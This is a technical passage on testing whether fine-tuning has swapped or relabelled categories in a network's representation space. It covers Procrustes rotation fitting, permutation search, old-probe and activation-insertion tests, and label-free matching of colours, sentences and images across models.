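Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested how measures of this kind respond to shuffling in real models. They shuffled a growing share of the captions in a set of correctly paired image and caption embeddings, and measured how much each item's nearest neighbours agreed between the two sets. Agreement fell steadily as they shuffled more. They report that their results also hold for networks with random weights, so some of the shared structure may come from the inputs rather than from training.

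### Fitting a rotation, then a permutation

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that best lines up two sets of points whose names are known. Let A be the old table of embeddings and B the new one, both centred and with the categories in the same order. The method looks for the matrix Q that minimises

‖BQ − A‖², subject to QᵀQ = I.

The best Q is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BᵀA. The remaining error is ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values on the diagonal of Σ.

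If every hue has moved one corner around the hexagon, Q is a 60-degree rotation and the error is zero. If only red and yellow have changed places, the singular values are 3 and 2, so the error is 6 + 6 − 2 × (3 + 2) = 2. In that case the best Q is the identity, which matches four hues exactly and leaves red and yellow each at distance 1 from their old corners.

If the error is already small before fitting a rotation, the categories are where they were. If it becomes small only after the fit, the whole space may have turned, the neurons may have changed order, or the categories may have exchanged positions in a way that preserves the geometry. Neuron reordering is the easiest to recognise because, with enough varied inputs, Q has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The size of the rotation is less informative, since it can be large even when little has moved, as in McCann's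 comparison of two stages of training.

Leaving the categories in question out of the fit makes it possible to distinguish a rotation of the whole space from a relabelling. For the months, Q is fitted on thousands of other words, such as "ski" and "beach", and then applied to the months. If the whole space has rotated, each month will land on its own old position, but if only the months have moved round their circle, January will land on another month's. The test depends on the other words having kept their own arrangement.

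If a large error remains with the names kept in place, the next step is to reorder them. With six categories, a computer can try all 720 orders. With many more, the usual approach alternates between pairing the points that are closest under the current rotation and refitting the rotation to those pairs. Each step improves the fit, but the process can stop at a poor solution, so it has to be run from many different starting points.

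After red and yellow are swapped, 12 orderings of the hues reduce the error to zero. These are the swap itself and the swap combined with each of the hexagon's 11 rotations and reflections. The swap alone is the simplest explanation because it moves only two hues, and it is the only ordering that fits if Q is estimated from other items.

A search over many orders also tends to find one that fits the noise. It is safer to choose the order using half the inputs, then check on the other half that it still fits better than the original names.

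### What the old head and the rest of the network make of it

Another test is to run inputs through the fine-tuned network up to the chosen layer, then apply the head or probe saved before fine-tuning. If the confusion matrix is diagonal, the categories are still in their old regions. If each row has one filled cell and some of those cells are off the diagonal, the off-diagonal cells show which categories have changed places.

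If the errors are scattered, the space may have turned by some other angle, the neurons may have changed order, or the network may have lost the distinction. An accurate, newly fitted probe can rule out the last possibility. Applying the rotation fitted on other items and then retrying the old head tests for the first two.

A useful check is to apply the new head to the old activations, which should give the inverse permutation. If the old head labels the new activations for A as B, those for B as C and those for C as A, the new head should label the old activations for A as C. For a swap of two categories, both directions give the same result.

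These tests show where the categories are, but not whether the rest of the network uses those positions. You can check this by saving the average activation for red before fine-tuning and inserting it into the fine-tuned network at the same layer, in place of the network's own activation. The output should be "red" if red is still in its old place, and "yellow" if yellow has moved there and the later layers have adapted. Red's new activation should give "red" in either case, and random vectors of the same length should have no consistent effect. An unclear output isn't conclusive, because the later layers may never have received a vector like the one inserted.

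In a related intervention, Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors between language models. They fitted the map between models on 100,000 tokens paired by name, then tested vectors for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy on questions with two possible answers. They shuffled the order of the answers so that a general preference for answer (a) couldn't be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

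The table shows the ideal result of each test, assuming that the fine-tuned network still names every input correctly and that, in the two relabelling columns, items outside the family of categories have stayed in place. The distances and CKA are computed only over the categories within the family.

| Test | Neurons reordered | Whole space rotated | Geometry-preserving relabelling | Geometry-changing relabelling |
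|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA plots with separate axes | Same picture, perhaps turned or flipped | Same picture, perhaps turned or flipped | Same picture, perhaps turned or flipped | Same points, names in a new order |
| PCA plots with the first model's axes | Usually scrambled | Turned or distorted | Same points, names moved | Same points, names moved |
| Distances by name | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Some change |
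| CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 | Below 1 |
| Procrustes, names kept | No error | No error | No error | Error remains |
| Procrustes, fitted on other items | Categories in their own places | Categories in their own places | Categories in each other's places | Categories in each other's places |
| Permutation search | No better order | No better order | No better order | Better order found |
| Old head | Scattered errors | Depends on the rotation | Names exchanged | Names exchanged |
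| Old activation inserted | Unreliable | Depends on the rotation | Name of the category now there | Name of the category now there |

Relabellings that preserve geometry are the hardest to detect, because tests based only on distances within the family miss them. How much this matters in practice depends on how symmetric real categories are. Experiments that match two representations without using names give some idea of this symmetry.

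### Matching colours without their names

If a set of concepts is symmetric, like the hexagon of hues, at least two ways of matching them fit equally well. A method can match concepts correctly without names only if their arrangement is irregular enough to tell them apart.

The algorithm that Kawakita and colleagues used to match human colour ratings with GPT-4's minimises the Gromov–Wasserstein distance,

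Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l,

where D and D′ are the two tables of distances and Γᵢₖ is the weight of the match between colour i in the first table and colour k in the second. The cost is low when matched pairs of colours are about equally far apart in both tables. The search can get stuck, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times from different starting points and kept the result with the lowest cost.

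They also calculated the ordinary correlation between the tables with the names kept, and repeated both measurements for other sets of colour distances. The table compares each set with ratings from people with typical colour vision. LAB is a standard system for measuring colour differences, and the RGB distances are calculated directly from the colours' red, green and blue values.

| Source of colour distances | Correlation, names kept | Colours matched without names |
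|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations, but the algorithm matched 85 of the 93 colours for GPT-4 and only four for LAB. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that matching without names reveals fine structure that a correlation misses.

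LAB is a fixed formula, so its colours can't have swapped places, but the algorithm still matched almost all of them to the wrong names. A failed match is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning swapped a network's categories. Anyone checking for a swap should use the category names if they have them.

### Matching words and sentences

Researchers aligning word embeddings across languages faced this problem years earlier. Embeddings trained separately on two languages often have similar shapes, so a rotation can map many words close to their translations. Researchers first fitted the rotation using a small dictionary, then tried to fit it without one.

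Dar (2025) notes in *mini-vec2vec* that many of these later methods relied on extra clues such as word frequencies, and that one restarted its search 500 times to avoid bad solutions. Yin and colleagues add that such searches can fail even when a good linear map exists. The geometry may therefore contain enough information to match the words even when the algorithm fails to find the match.

Yin and colleagues' experiment with English and Chinese sentences illustrates this. They used two separate sets of 30,000 sentences from TED talks and five models for each language. They measured error as the share of wrong candidates that ranked above the correct translation, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for guessing. Matching one English model with one Chinese model gave an average error of 0.277.

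They then combined the five models for each language. This required no translations because all five had processed the same sentences. The error fell to 0.0018. In one run, the correct Chinese sentence ranked first for 89.5% of the English sentences, close to the 92.9% for a map fitted on known translations.

Two models of the same language are easier to match. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one text model's embeddings into another's without using any sentences that both models have processed. The method trains a translator alongside a second network that learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and it penalises changes in the similarities between sentences. Among 8,192 candidates, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair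 of models.

Vec2vec had more trouble with other material. Its accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% on medical records, and from 0% to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, which learned from both images and text. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) instead averaged over random seeds and found that vec2vec's ranking error on ordinary text was 0.41, not much better than guessing.

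Dar's simpler method is more reliable. It groups each model's embeddings into 20 or 30 clusters and looks for the permutation π of the clusters that maximises

Σ Sᵢⱼ S′_{π(i)π(j)}, summed over all i and j,

where S and S′ contain the similarities between clusters in the two models. After repeating this 30 times, it uses the matched clusters to pair up sentences roughly, fits a rotation with Procrustes and refines it. It matched 96% to 100% of sentences correctly for every pair of models, in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

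This is strong evidence against any large-scale symmetry in text embeddings. If the sentences had an exact mirror image, for example, each run would have had about an even chance of settling on the wrong version. Dar ran the method three times in each direction for ten pairs of models, and the small spread of the scores suggests that all 60 runs found the right one. A coin would come up heads 60 times in a row about once in 10^18 attempts. (For one pair, Dar raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30 because the method often reached a poorer solution with 20.)

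Another of Jha and colleagues' results bears directly on fine-tuning. Three of their models, E5, GTE and Stella, are built on BERT, and the researchers could match their embeddings without translation. When they compared the raw embeddings of one model with those of another, the closest match was the correct sentence 99% to 100% of the time. The same comparison between models built on different networks found almost none of the correct matches.

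This is probably because the three models started from the same pretrained weights and kept much of the original orientation through extensive further training. The embeddings had moved a good deal, with average cosine similarities of only 0.38 to 0.68 between models. But a wholesale relabelling in any one model would have made the direct match fail.

### Matching images and words

Matching images to words is a harder test because vision and language models learn from completely different data. In 2025, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers averaged a vision model's embeddings for each class of image and a language model's embeddings for prompts naming each class. They then looked for the permutation that best matched the distances between classes in the two models. With ten classes, they could find the exact best of all 3,628,800 permutations.

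Most combinations of models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The best vision models matched 80% of the classes on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, a larger set of images with the same ten classes. At 80%, about two of the ten classes were mismatched on average, although nobody had swapped anything. Someone who relied on geometry alone could mistake such an error for a relabelling.

Some failures came from the search. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the exact solution placed every class correctly, while two standard methods that stopped at local solutions were right 33.5% and 38.0% of the time.

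Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, though some sets of up to about 40 classes still matched well. These were favourable cases, because the researchers had used the correct pairings to select classes that the two models arranged similarly. They also suggested that symmetry might cause ambiguous matches.

The 2026 follow-up by Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues matched tens of thousands of individual images and captions. It first aligned clusters, as Dar had done, then alternated between pairing points and fitting a rotation. The ranking error averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of vision and language models. CLIP, which learned from 400 million paired images and captions, had an error of 0.0006. Images matched by the follow-up's method therefore usually landed near captions of the right general kind, but not on their own captions.

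The follow-up also found that CKA predicted where matching would work, accounting for 69% of the variation in the error across pairs of models from seven scientific fields. But calculating CKA requires knowing which items correspond, so you can't use it to predict whether matching without names will succeed.

To find out why the method fails, Yin and colleagues ran it on the same kinds of image and text models. They counted a ranking error above 0.05 as a failure, and 68 of 105 attempts failed. None of the 105 failed when they combined several models on each side before running the method, as they had for English and Chinese. They then checked whether the better map would have scored higher on the original measure, which the search was designed to maximise.

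In 44 of 48 partial failures, the correct map fitted the geometry better than the map the search found, so the search had missed a better solution. In 17 other cases the match was close to random. In 15 of these, the wrong map fitted better than the correct one, so a longer search wouldn't have helped. The same thing happened in attempts to match X-rays and other medical images with their captions, and molecules with their descriptions.

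A better text model can also improve the match. Balestriero and LeCun trained one with 109 million parameters for *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). Using the follow-up's matching method, they classified 86.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any paired examples. They also prove that the averages and covariances of two unpaired datasets aren't enough to find the rotation between them. For example, PCA's signs are arbitrary because covariances can determine the axes but not which way each one points. Finding each axis's direction requires finer details of the shape.

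The approach has also been applied to brain scans. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that rotations found without any shared samples could translate between embeddings of scans from different people looking at natural images.

### How symmetric natural concepts are

The high matching rates suggest that large collections of natural concepts are far from symmetric. Colours, sentences and many everyday objects are spaced irregularly enough for most of them to be identified by their spacing. Relabelling such a collection would almost certainly change some distances between named items, so comparing distances by name should reveal the relabelling.

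The low rates are harder to interpret because they could mean that the concepts have an approximate symmetry, that the two models arrange them differently, that the data are noisy or that the search got stuck. LAB's 4.3% doesn't show that colours are symmetric, since the same human ratings matched GPT-4 almost perfectly.

Most of these experiments also compare large, varied collections. A small group within such a collection, such as the months, can still be nearly symmetric, even if each month can be identified by its relation to the other words. The symmetry can be exact when people design the categories or training makes them regular, as in modular addition or a classifier with equally spaced classes.

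You can measure the symmetry of a set of categories directly by matching the set with itself. To do this, you calculate the distances between the categories from half of the inputs and find the reordering of the names that changes those distances least. You then calculate the distances from the other half, keeping the names in their original order. If the two halves differ from each other by as much as the best reordering differs from the original, you can't reliably identify the categories from the geometry. You can then tell whether they have changed places only by using the head, an intervention or items outside the family.
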